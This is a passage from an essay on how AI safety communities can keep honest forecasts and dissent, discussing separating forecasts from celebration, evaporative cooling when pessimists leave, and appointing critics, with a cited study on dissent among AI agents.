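Another remedy is to separate forecasting from encouragement. A safety team might review its written forecasts on Monday and celebrate its progress on Friday, so that nobody feels pressure to soften a forecast or has to bring up a bleak one during the celebration. The case for this is mostly theoretical. Zvi Mowshowitz kept the two separate on his own at the 2025 Solstice, where he felt hopeful but did not change his forecast, though others may find this harder. Raymond Arnold combined them at the same event by announcing his forecast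 from the stage. Some people would find a celebration hollow if nobody could mention the odds.

Communities can also let people leave or change their minds without losing standing, which would lower *k* in Weatherall and O'Connor's formula. If *k* were 0.005 instead of 0.01, washing would score 0.945 and not washing 0.925, so the physician would wash her hands. Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety workers, so the formula gives a reason to try this remedy but doesn't show that it works.

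Making it easier to leave could also speed up evaporative cooling. To guard against this, a group can keep surveying former members and separately report how answers changed among people who took both surveys. In the earlier example, the average falls from 55% to 15% when Ruth and Sam resign, but Ines and Tomas average 15% in both surveys. Anyone who saw both comparisons would know that the average fell because the pessimists left, not because the group had found good news.

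Keeping dissenters is harder. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* advises groups not to expel anyone until well after it seems justified. Yudkowsky thought that one articulate person who disagrees with everything can make milder critics feel less exposed, though he admitted that his theory of forum moderation might not have worked very well in practice. The post about FTX suggested recruiting more members who are only moderately engaged, since they might find it easier to criticise the movement. One reader agreed, because such people have less of their identity and reputation invested in it.

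A group that has no dissenters can appoint some. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a *New York Times* report that American intelligence agencies set up "red teams" to look for weaknesses in their 2007 assessment of Iran's nuclear programme. But people can argue a position because it is their job and then carry on as before. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* found something similar in AI agents. Temporary dissent helped groups built on one model, but it helped groups built on another only when the agents revised their beliefs. A safety team that appoints a critic should therefore record how often the criticism changes its plans.
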